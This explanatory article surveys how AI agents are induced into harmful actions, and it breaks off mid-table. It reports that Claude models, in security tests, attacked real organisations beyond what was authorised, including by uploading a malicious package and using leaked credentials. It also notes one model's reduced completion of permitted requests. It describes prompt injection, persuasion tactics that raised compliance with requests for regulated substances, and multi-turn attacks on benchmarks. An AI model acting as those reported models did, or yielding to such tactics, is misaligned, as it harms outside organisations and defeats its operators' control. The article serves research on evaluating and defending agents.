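# Induced errors in AI agents: adversarial persuasion, injected content and the effect of context length

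## What an agent is and what counts as an induced error

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop: it chooses an action, sees the result and chooses again until it has finished its task. The actions are tool calls, which software carries out to do things like send an email, run code or buy something. The results come back as text, much of it written by strangers, who can therefore influence what the agent does next. An induced error is a harmful or unauthorised action that an agent takes because an adversary shaped what it read. Research on induced errors draws on computer security, where mixing instructions with data has long caused problems, and on the study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a chatbot answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. An agent's error can spend money or delete a file, whereas a chatbot only produces text.

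### The agent loop

A shopping agent, for example, might have the job of buying the cheapest suitable item. The company that runs it has written a system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of everything the model reads, which describes the job and three tools: search the shop, open a product page and place an order. A user asks for a two-metre USB cable. The model reads all this and writes a tool call to search for cables. Software runs the search and adds the results, twenty names with prices, to the end of the text. The model reads the whole text again and writes a call to open the page of the cheapest cable, which is one metre long. In its next two calls, it opens the page of the second cheapest, which is the right length, and orders it. The loop of tool calls and results ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call.

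*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software first turns the text into tokens, units that are often a word or part of one. The model then produces more tokens, which form either a final reply or a request for a tool call. After a tool call, the software appends the output to the text and queries the model again. The new text begins with an exact copy of the old text, so each choice depends on everything that came before. The model's context is all the text in front of it at a given step, and its context window is the largest number of tokens it can handle at once, including its own output. An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on a single request and use up the window. Codex handles this through compaction, which replaces a conversation that has passed a certain size with a shorter list of items that represents it.

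Text from several sources enters this one stream. The system prompt comes from the company, the request from the user, and the product names and descriptions from sellers. If the agent keeps a memory between tasks, the stream also contains notes from earlier sessions, such as a delivery address. Only the company and the user have authority over the agent. The sellers' text is untrusted content, meaning text from a source with no right to instruct the agent.

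The interface that Codex uses labels each item of the initial prompt with a role, which Bolin lists from highest to lowest priority as system, developer, user and assistant. But the model learns to heed these labels in training, and nothing in the loop itself prevents a sentence in a product description from affecting the next action. The labels are also coarse. For example, Codex gives the user role to a description of the working folder that the user never typed. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) says that current agents are vulnerable because they combine trusted instructions and outside data in a "unified input", and attackers exploit the lack of separation.

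### Induced errors and their neighbours

To test whether an error was induced, an evaluator can remove the adversary's text, run the task again, and check whether the agent still takes the harmful action. A model's output varies from run to run, so a single rerun is weak evidence, and the evaluator has to compare how often the harmful action occurs with and without the text.

Suppose the shopping agent orders the wrong cable because the model misread a table of lengths. This is an unprompted mistake, because nobody tried to mislead the model. The owner may not care whether an error was induced or unprompted, but the distinction matters for prevention, because a model that makes fewer mistakes of its own is not always harder to attack. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public contest in which more than 400 people attacked 13 leading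 models. The models differed sharply in how many attacks succeeded, and the differences did not consistently follow capability.

In open misuse, a user asks for something harmful and the model supplies it. This is not an induced error, because nobody has misled the agent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations in which people tried to use its Claude models for scams, surveillance and influence campaigns, among other things. If such a user gets the model to comply by inventing a false identity or wearing down a refusal, the result is an induced error. Real cases will often fall somewhere between open misuse and induced error.

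Misaligned conduct with no adversary is the hardest category to separate from induced error, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives the clearest examples. In four incidents, Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to get secret information out of a fictional target. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository of Python software, and then used credentials leaked by one of the 15 systems that installed it to enter a security vendor's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target.

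This resembles an induced error only in that the models read something false and then did harm. Nobody meant to mislead them, and the false statement explains less of their behaviour than Anthropic first thought. In July 2026 the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript, with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the behaviour did not meaningfully change. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the conduct to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness in pursuit of the task. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack significantly less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it.

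Such conduct can also occur without a false prompt about the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes tests in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately enabled internet access. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. A single event can still fall into both categories. If an adversary gave a reckless model a false premise, the premise and the model's recklessness would both contribute to the harm.

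### Two places for the adversary

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLAB*, a benchmark of attacks that unfold over many steps, write an agent's work as a trace:

(p₁, a₁, o₁, r₁), (p₂, a₂, o₂, r₂), …, (pₙ, aₙ, oₙ, rₙ)

Here *p* is the user's prompt, *a* is the agent's action, *o* is the observation from the environment, and *r* is the agent's response to the user. In the shop, *p* is the request for a cable, *a* is the search, *o* is the list of results, and *r* is whatever the agent reports. The notation also covers the common case in which the user gives only one instruction.

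When the user is the adversary, some of the prompts are hostile. The adversary can also be the environment, in which case the user is honest but some of the agent's observations are hostile, such as a web page, an email or a comment in a code repository. Either attack succeeds if the agent's actions together accomplish the adversary's task, even if no single action looks harmful. Some adversaries see only the agent's actions and responses, while others can also read its reasoning.

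A malicious user can attack only his own copy of the agent, as Jiang and colleagues point out, whereas text planted in the environment can compromise agents that serve other people. The agent should also respond to the two differently, because a user has authority to give it instructions and a seller does not. It has to judge a user's request and decline it if it is harmful, but it should disregard any instruction in a seller's product description and continue buying the cable.

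Prompt injection, which CAISI calls "agent hijacking", means planting text so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Hostile observations can also influence an agent without giving it an order. *AgentLAB* includes an attack on a shopping agent that has been instructed to favour low prices. The agent repeatedly encounters product descriptions and search results that promote other considerations, such as brand. Each passage looks harmless by itself, but together they change what the agent buys. Memory poisoning, in which an adversary plants an entry that the agent will retrieve in a later task, also counts as an attack from the environment in this scheme.

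A model can improve against one kind of adversary and get worse against the other. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, includes tests of the model as an agent without its production safeguards, in which it refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. On every prompt injection evaluation in the card, it roughly matched or outperformed its predecessor, Opus 5.

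### Three quantities called length

Claims that agents become less safe in "long" interactions can refer to the number of tokens in the context, the number of turns between user and agent, or the number of pieces of untrusted content that the agent has read. These often rise together, but they need not:

| Situation | Tokens in context | Turns | Untrusted pieces read |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user pastes in the company's own long manual | Many | 1 | 0 |
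| The user and the agent exchange forty short messages each | Few | 40 | 0 |
| The user makes one request and the agent opens forty sellers' pages | Many | 1 | 40 |
| The software then compacts the context | Few | 1 | 40 |

In the last row, compaction shortens the context, but the agent has still read the forty pages, and anything the summary keeps from them can continue to influence it. The meaning of "turn" also varies. Bolin counts everything from the user's message to the agent's closing reply as one turn, however many tool calls come between them, while each step in the trace of Jiang and colleagues has its own action.

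More turns give a hostile user more chances to change approach after a refusal. More tokens may weaken the effect of instructions that appear much earlier in the text. More pieces of untrusted content raise the odds that at least one contains an attack. If one page in a thousand carried an attack, an agent that opened a single page would encounter one 0.1% of the time, and an agent that opened forty would encounter one about 4% of the time, even if length had no effect on the model. If all three quantities increase together in an experiment, researchers can't tell which one caused the errors.

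### Success, refusal and utility

The usual measure of an attack is its success rate, the share of test cases in which the adversary achieves its goal. In AgentDojo, a test framework from ETH Zurich that CAISI used, each case pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious "injection task" hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the injection task. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent still completes with a defence in place. Both figures are needed to judge a defence, because a shopping agent that never opened a product page would be safe from hostile sellers but couldn't buy anything.

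The refusal rate, the share of requests that a model declines, is relevant mainly when the user is malicious. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that most jailbreak studies treat refusal as the same thing as safety, and that researchers increasingly question this. Refusal is also harder to measure in agents, because a model may carry out half of a harmful task before it stops. The AgentHarm benchmark therefore uses a graded score for how much of the task the agent completed.

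The way success is judged can also greatly change an attack's measured success rate. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models, Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B. Attacks that translated the request into a rarely used language succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when another language model judged whether the reply was specific and convincing. In many of the supposed successes with Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English.

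Then there is the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*K*

Nguyen and colleagues calculate that at *q* = 1%, the chance of at least one success is about 60% after 90 attempts, although the attack itself has not improved. Comparing a success rate for one attempt with a rate for 90 is like comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another, an analogy Chouldechova and colleagues use for mismatched success rates.

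In tests on agents, the success rate also rises with repeated attempts, but less steeply than the formula would give. In tests published in January 2025, CAISI tried five injection tasks on an agent running the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average success rate was 57% after one attempt and 80% after 25. The technology news site VentureBeat reported Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). A prompt injection attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% by the 200th with safeguards on. In a constrained coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

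With a one-attempt success rate of 57% or 17.8%, the formula gives practically 100% after that many attempts. The measured rate is lower, probably because the average combines cases of very different difficulty, where some attacks succeed within a few tries and others hardly ever do. So the success rate over repeated attempts can't be calculated from the one-attempt rate and has to be measured.

The success rate also depends on the attackers' skill. When CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks specifically for that version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the success rate in one AgentDojo environment rose from 11% for the strongest existing attack to 81% for the strongest new one. When enough people make enough attempts, it matters more whether any attack works than how often attacks work. CAISI reports at least one success against every model in the public contest, which had more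 than 250,000 attempts.

Repeating a harmful request can get a model to comply, even if the attacker has no skill. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023, 100 times each, without rewording them and with ordinary sampling settings. By the stricter of their judges, half of the requests got at least one harmful answer, so a single refusal from that model was poor evidence that it would refuse the next time.

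## Persuasion in conversation

A user who keeps repeating a harmful request may eventually get an answer, and persuasion can raise the chance of success on each attempt. Persuasion takes no technical skill. The user might mention an expert's approval, claim a bond with the model, or make a milder request first. These tactics often work on language models, as they do on people.

### The Wharton experiments

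A group including the psychologist Robert Cialdini and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School ran two large experiments to test seven principles of persuasion that Cialdini had described in people. According to these principles, people tend to defer to authority, stick to earlier commitments, help those they like, return favours (reciprocity), value what is scarce, copy others (social proof) and favour their own group (unity).

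Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, held 28,000 conversations with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. They asked it either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. Each request had a version that used a persuasion principle and a control version that did not. In the authority pair, for example, an expert vouched for the request in the persuasion version, and someone with no expertise did so in the control. The model complied in about 33% of the control conversations and 72% of those with persuasion.

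The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, which all reasoned before they answered. This time every request was for help making a regulated substance. The researchers piloted a long list of substances from US drug and chemical schedules, then picked six that the models neither always refused nor always helped with. They again wrote matched pairs of prompts, similar in length, tone and context. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of the three models, six substances, seven principles and two prompt versions, for a total of 126,000.

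Newer models often hedge, so the researchers scored answers on three levels. A refusal counted as no compliance, an answer that named ingredients but left out details such as quantities or temperatures counted as partial, and a specific procedure counted as full. Another language model scored the answers, and its ratings correlated with those of two human raters at about 0.73. According to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, a news report on the study, the human raters checked 70 conversations. Dolan also describes the main result as compliance "in some capacity", which means it includes partial answers.

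Compliance rose from 35.3% in the controls to 51.3% with persuasion. It rose in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. The table gives the results by principle, with the 2025 figures for the insult request alongside:

| Principle | GPT-4o mini, insult (2025) | Three reasoning models, regulated substances (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
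| Unity | 2% → 47% | 23% → 45% |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 57% → 76% |
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 25% → 35% |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 54% → 63% |
| Liking | 28% → 50% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 24% → 31% |

### How far the results reach

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the principles, because the size of each effect depended heavily on how they worded the prompts. Scarcity added 72 points in 2025 and only 9 in 2026. In the 2025 control column, compliance ranged from 2% to 90%, although every prompt asked for the same insult without the principle under test. Single pairs can also differ far more than the averages. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's own magazine, reports that one unity pair raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%. *SycoEval-EM* (2026), by contrast, found that five persuasion tactics worked about equally well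 in simulated emergency-care conversations, with models giving way 35.1% to 39.3% of the time.

Meincke and colleagues call the models' behaviour "parahuman" and regard it as a general property of language models. A test of an eighth technique, door-in-the-face, complicates this because the effect differed between models. In this technique, someone asks for a large favour, is refused and then asks for a smaller one, which people grant more often than if they had heard only the smaller request. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested it on nine models in August 2026, using 60 requests for a negative opinion about a type of institution. Claude Opus 5 answered the smaller request 29.3% of the time when asked directly and 65.8% of the time after refusing the larger one. Three other Claude models also became more compliant. But compliance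 fell by 23.0 percentage points on Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 15.5 on GPT-5.6 sol and by 16.0 on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had yielded to persuasion in the Wharton study.

The technique also failed to make any model significantly more compliant on refusals that Jordan collected from public benchmarks, and it made Opus 5 less compliant by 13.3 points. Most of these refusals were responses to requests for something usable, such as instructions or code. A technique that works on people can therefore raise or lower a model's compliance, depending on the model and what the user asks for.

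Jordan's controls also bear on commitment, the strongest principle in both Wharton studies. In the example commitment pair from Meincke and colleagues, the control is the target request alone, while the treatment adds an earlier exchange in which the model answers an easier request. The mere presence of an extra exchange seems unlikely to explain the effect, since a harmless warm-up question lowered compliance on all nine of Jordan's models, although with a different kind of request. Jordan suggests that models tend to continue the policy of their own previous turn. If so, a model that has helped is likely to help again, and one that has refused is likely to refuse again if the new request falls within the scope of its refusal.

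The choice of substances limits the Wharton result in another way. Persuasion has most room to change the outcome when a model is already wavering, and the researchers selected requests on which the models wavered. The rise from 35.3% to 51.3% multiplies the odds of compliance by about 1.9:

(0.513 / 0.487) ÷ (0.353 / 0.647) ≈ 1.9

If the same factor applied to a request that a model grants 1% of the time, persuasion would raise the rate to only about 1.9%. Nobody knows whether it does, but most refusals seem firmer than those in the study. Jordan sent refused benchmark prompts, excluding the most harmful, to six models four more times. Depending on the model, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the prompts got a mixture of refusals and answers.

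The models in the Wharton study only produced text. They had no tools, and the scoring measured how detailed an answer was, not whether the procedure would work. An agent that gives in to persuasion still has to complete a series of actions, and tests of tool-using agents over several turns are better evidence of whether it will. The prompts were also all in English, and the three models were the smaller, cheaper ones in their makers' ranges.

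### Why social pressure might work

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on models, but they conjecture that both main stages of training contribute. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in human text, in which people defer to experts, return favours and keep their commitments, and it may learn to continue these patterns. In post-training, developers tune the model on example replies and usually also on people's choices between replies, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people reward answers that seem polite and cooperative, they may also teach the model to give in to social pressure.

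The closest evidence concerns sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) investigates its origin by comparing base models, which have had only pretraining, with their post-trained versions, across several models including Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Base models already deferred to a claim in the prompt, so this habit comes from pretraining. But when a user challenged an answer without giving any reason, the base models mostly kept it, while every post-trained version abandoned its answers more often than its base did.

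*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) supports this with evidence from inside a model. It identifies attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that carry a stated opinion into the model's answer. These heads were already active in the base version of Llama 3.1-8B. In the post-trained version, the ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect, while the heads that retrieve the answer itself had barely changed.

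It is less clear that human raters cause the sycophancy that post-training adds. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites earlier findings that some kinds of sycophancy grow after training on preferences, possibly because the preferences favour replies that affirm the user's view. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracks the open models SmolLM3, OLMo and Tülu 3 through their training stages and attributes most sycophancy to pretraining and to tuning on example replies, with preferences playing a secondary role.

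Both stages therefore contribute to sycophancy, but extending this to harmful requests is still conjecture. These studies tested whether a model adopts or abandons an answer, whereas the Wharton models complied with requests that their developers had trained them to refuse. The comparison would also be hard to repeat for refusals, because a base model has no refusal training for persuasion to overcome.

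Models yield to persuasion in some of the same patterns as people. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, asked eight models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to judge 78 moral dilemmas on a seven-point scale, and then showed them an argument for a different position. When that position was one or two points away, the models closed 30% to 50% of the gap. At four points or more, they closed only 7% to 24%. This effect of distance largely disappeared on factual questions. A view generally had more influence when the prompt presented it as the model's own earlier answer, which resembles people's attachment to past commitments. In a group discussion, the more capable models resisted a majority but gave way when everyone else disagreed with them. These similarities are what one would expect of models trained on human text, but they don't prove that the text is the cause.

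### What reasoning changes

Persuasion raised compliance by 39 percentage points in the 2025 Wharton study and by 16 in the 2026 one, in which the models reasoned before answering. Reasoning may not explain the smaller effect, because the 2026 study also used newer models and dropped the easy insult request. The researchers ran every model with reasoning on, so the study shows that reasoning models can still be persuaded but not how much reasoning helped them resist.

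The models' written reasoning contains some clues and, for instance, sometimes identified an attempt at flattery. In Dolan's report, Meincke and Shapiro say that compliance falls sharply when a newer model detects a persuasion tactic, though they give no figures. Detection can't easily explain the drops Jordan measured, since none of the 5,400 replies in the door-in-the-face condition mentioned a tactic.

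*Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes a cleaner comparison by running the same model with reasoning on and off. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-32B and Hunyuan-7B, all released in 2025. Each model answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, then read another model's argument for a wrong answer to each question it had got right. Reasoning lowered the share of these wrong answers that the models adopted by 3.4 percentage points on average, or by 10.4 points when the argument came with the other model's reasoning. Asking non-reasoning models to think step by step also helped, but less.

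A model can also reason its way into accepting a bad argument. One model was asked which animals most pandemic influenza viruses come from. After reading an argument for "humans", it worked through the supposed evidence and concluded that pandemics come from humans because the virus has to adapt to them. Reasoning may still work better on factual questions, where a model can check an argument against what it knows, than on a user's claims of authority or kinship, which it usually has no way to check.

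### Length mistaken for strength

The 10.4-point figure comes from tests in which the persuader's reasoning made its arguments much more effective. To find out why, Zhao and colleagues took arguments written by Hunyuan-7B and replaced the reasoning with other text. They then measured how often Qwen2.5-7B, a small non-reasoning model in a version from January 2025, gave up a correct answer for the wrong one:

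| Text added to the argument | Share persuaded |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| The persuader's real reasoning | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random tokens of the same length | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

Most of the benefit of real reasoning thus came from its length. The argument succeeded 47.0% of the time with 20 tokens of padding and 67.8% of the time with 1,000. Stating the conclusion also helped. A single statement surrounded by padding persuaded the model about 73% of the time, and ten statements in the same amount of text did no better. Content could still make the argument less persuasive, as the last row shows, probably because the borrowed reasoning was flawed or contradicted the argument.

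Zhao and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards longer answers. The padding may instead have weakened the question's influence on the model's answer, since it came between the two. The substitution test also used only one small model as its target, and larger models may be less easily swayed by padding. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one option D. When the researchers swapped them in a separate check, the persuasion rates changed, but the differences between models persisted.

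### Persuasion before a task

If persuasion changed how an agent worked later, an adversary could influence a task without mentioning it. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion Propagation in LLM Agents*, looked for this effect, mainly in agents running GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. They asked the agent for its view on a controversial topic, such as university tenure, then gave it a one-sentence argument for the opposite view. The agent had to say whether it agreed, restate the position and name a consideration it would apply in future. It then did an unrelated task, either web research or a coding problem. For comparison, other agents had a neutral conversation of similar length before the task, or no conversation.

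Compared with the neutral conversation, persuasion made web research take 56% longer and cover 16% more websites. But the averages for all three groups suggest a different reading:

| Measure | No conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasive conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research time | 83 s | 61 s | 96 s |
| Websites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding time | 21 s | 51 s | 25 s |

The agents behaved much the same after a persuasive conversation as with no conversation at all, but differently after a neutral one. The difference in behaviour between the persuasive and neutral conditions may therefore have more to do with the neutral text than with persuasion. It was about the same whether or not the agent had changed its view, and the agents that were easier to persuade did not reliably change their behaviour more. The changes of view are also hard to interpret, because Llama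 3.1-8B, one of the other models tested, kept a changed view most often when nobody had used a persuasion tactic on it.

Jeong and colleagues still attribute the differences to persuasion, but they have better evidence that a belief stated in the task instructions can affect an agent's behavior. Agents told at the start of a task that they believed the unrelated claim made 27% fewer searches and visited 17% fewer pages than agents given a neutral statement. Agents told that they disbelieved the claim searched about as much as the neutral group. This is the effect of an instruction, though, and an adversary who could write an agent's instructions would have little need to persuade it. The study also used only five tasks of each kind and measured working habits rather than harmful actions.

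## Harmful tasks reached over several turns

A user can ask an agent for a harmful task one piece at a time instead of persuading it to accept the task. Each piece may look like ordinary work even if the agent would refuse the whole.

### What a single request leaves out

Suppose an office assistant can read customer records and send emails. Employees routinely ask for both, and neither request alone reveals whether the user plans to send the records to a stranger. A filter that examines one request at a time receives the same input from honest and dishonest employees, so it can't block the dishonest ones without also blocking the honest ones. *MT-AgentRisk*, one of the benchmarks used in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026), consists of such cases. Every user turn in its harmful conversations is permissible by itself, and each harmful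 conversation is paired with a harmless one that involves the same tools.

Circumstances can also change during a conversation. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of long conversations with agents, gives the example of an approval that lapses before the agent acts.

Unlike the filter, the agent has the whole conversation in its context and could connect the requests, but models often fail to do so. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) tested three assistants that looked robust when a simulated user stated a harmful aim in one message. The assistants complied substantially more when the user spread the same aim over a conversation. An agent's earlier help may also make it more likely to comply with later requests, since commitment strongly increased compliance in the Wharton experiments.

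### AgentHarm and STING

The most detailed comparison of single requests with conversations takes its tasks from an older benchmark, *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024). *AgentHarm* contains 110 openly malicious tasks, written by hand, in 11 categories such as fraud and harassment. Each task requires two to eight simulated tools, so the agent does no real damage. Handwritten checks test whether the agent called the right tools, in the right order and with the right details, and an agent that passes only some of them gets partial credit. The score therefore measures competence as well as willingness, and an agent that agrees to a task but does it badly scores low. Without a jailbreak, Mistral Large 2 scored 82.2% and refused 1.1% of the tasks, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 13.5% and refused 85.2%.

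In AgentHarm the user sends one message, and the agent works until it stops. Andriushchenko and colleagues list the lack of follow-up messages as a limitation. *Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this limitation with STING, an automated test in which language models play a user who pursues the harmful task over several messages and reacts to the agent's replies. One judge model checks whether the agent refused, and another checks whether it did what the user requested in that message. Both judges agreed well with human annotators. The refusal judge, for example, was right in 98% of the cases it flagged as refusals and caught 93% of the refusals the annotators identified.

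Talokar and colleagues used 44 AgentHarm behaviours, each in four variants that differ in detail and in whether they hint at which tools to use. For each of the resulting 176 prompts, the simulated user could try up to ten strategies. Each strategy was a new conversation of up to ten turns, and testing on a prompt stopped after the first complete success. The five target models date from late 2025. The table gives their AgentHarm scores in English, with results for X-Teaming, an earlier multi-turn test designed for chatbots, in the last column:

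| Model | Single request | STING, up to 5 strategies | STING, up to 10 strategies | X-Teaming, up to 5 strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 | 15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 | 13.8 |

The score roughly doubled for three of the models. In *How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where much of the team works, Tarun says they had expected a rise but its size surprised them.

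### More turns or more attempts

The main doubt about this comparison is that each prompt's STING score is the highest from all the strategies tried. Talokar and colleagues describe the single-request baseline only as the original AgentHarm prompts and mention no repeats, so the table appears to compare one attempt with the best of up to ten. Some of the gap would then appear even if extra turns had no effect.

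AgentHarm gives a rough idea of how much extra attempts are worth. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran three models five times on each task, using a jailbreak and a single user message, and kept the best score:

| Model (2024) | Average attempt | Best of five | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7 | 83.7 | 13.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.1 | 79.7 | 14.6 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 67.4 | 90.8 | 23.4 |

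With five strategies, STING added 32.7 points to the single-request score for Qwen3-Next, 26.0 for DeepSeek-V3.2, 12.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 5.4 for GPT-5.1 and 1.7 for Gemini 3 Flash. If five attempts added 13 to 23 points here too, they could explain the whole gain for the last three models, but would leave roughly 9 to 20 points unexplained for Qwen3-Next and 3 to 13 for DeepSeek-V3.2. This estimate is rough because the 2024 models were different, had already received a jailbreak and ran with more randomness in their output.

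The remaining difference may not come from the number of turns either, since the simulated user also presented the task differently and responded to refusals. A fairer baseline would give the adversary ten differently worded single requests and keep the best result. For Gemini 3 Flash, there may be no real difference, because its scores of 45.9 and 50.9 each have a margin of error of about six points. Those margins may be too narrow if they were calculated as if four variants of the same task were independent.

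Extra attempts and turns don't automatically raise the score. X-Teaming had up to five strategies and several turns, yet it scored lower than a single request on every model. Talokar and colleagues attribute this to X-Teaming being designed for chatbots. STING's results also depended on how strong the simulated user was. When the researchers used weaker models for the user and the judges, Qwen3-Next's average score in three languages fell from 69.7 to 58.8.

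### Newer models

Later tests separate some of these factors. Asif and colleagues tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.6, in simulated workplaces where each scenario has its own policies. They measured the share of conversations in which the agent did something prohibited, first with the conversation cut off after one, four or eight turns, and then at full length. In another comparison, the adversary could not see the agent's replies and so could not adapt to them. The table shows five of the models, with all figures in per cent:

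| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full length | Adversary cannot see replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12 | 24 | 33 | 41 | 25 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 | 37 |

The rate rose with length for all 13 models, and adaptation made it 1.6 to 4 times as high. The strongest models still rarely failed. However, caution made Opus 4.6 somewhat less useful, as it completed only 74% of closely matched requests that the policies allowed.

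The increase with length is partly a result of the test design. Many of these attacks begin with ordinary work, so an adversary stopped after one turn may not yet have asked for anything prohibited. A low rate at one turn therefore doesn't show that the agent would refuse a direct request. Repeating runs had about as large an effect as adding turns. The share of set-ups in which GPT-4o failed at least once rose from 23% with one run to 42% with five.

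Asif and colleagues also plotted when failures occurred in 16 unsafe conversations. None happened in the first four turns, and half had happened by turn 11. This timing can't be typical of every model, because Mistral Large 3 failed in 35% of conversations within four turns.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) avoids the best-of-ten problem by averaging over ten runs of each scenario. Reflection, an AI company, tested its own model Beam and 12 other open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. In the first test, the agent received a fixed record of earlier work and had to decide whether to take an unsafe next step. Eight of the models, including Beam, never took it. In the second test, a simulated user began with a legitimate request and pursued a harmful goal over at most 15 turns. The same eight models complied in 4.4% to 37.0% of conversations, with Beam at 14.5%.

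The two tests used different scenarios and different scoring. In the conversations, a single practical step towards the harmful goal could count as compliance even if the agent later refused. The difference is therefore not a clean measure of what conversation adds. The results do suggest that developers can reduce the problem, because compliance in conversation fell sharply between successive versions of the same model families:

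| Earlier version | Complied | Later version | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 52.7% | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 4.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 23.3% | Kimi K3 | 7.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.0% | GLM-5.3 | 9.8% |

In *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026), agents first made harmless edits to office documents and later received a risky request. The researchers judged only the resulting files, not the agents' replies, and counted a failure only if a file ended up in a state they had defined as unsafe. Across nine models this happened 44.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. Determining whether the harmless edits contributed would also require the failure rate for the risky request alone.

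An agent's own steps, as opposed to a user's turns, have no consistent effect on refusal. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how often models refused AgentHarm tasks in a single reply and when working through the whole task as an agent. Four of the eight models refused more often in the longer test and four less often, but the prompts and tools also differed between the tests.

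### How soon an agent fails

A final success rate leaves out how much effort the adversary needed. Talokar and colleagues therefore count the strategies tried before the first success and analyse this number with survival analysis, the statistics that medical researchers use for the time until a patient relapses or dies. Let *D*(*s*) be the share of harmful tasks on which the adversary has succeeded by strategy *s*. Their summary measure, Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery (RMJD), adds up these shares over a budget of *S* strategies:

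RMJD = *D*(1) + *D*(2) + … + *D*(*S*)

As an invented example, suppose two agents each face ten harmful tasks and the adversary has three strategies for each:

| | *D*(1) | *D*(2) | *D*(3) | RMJD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
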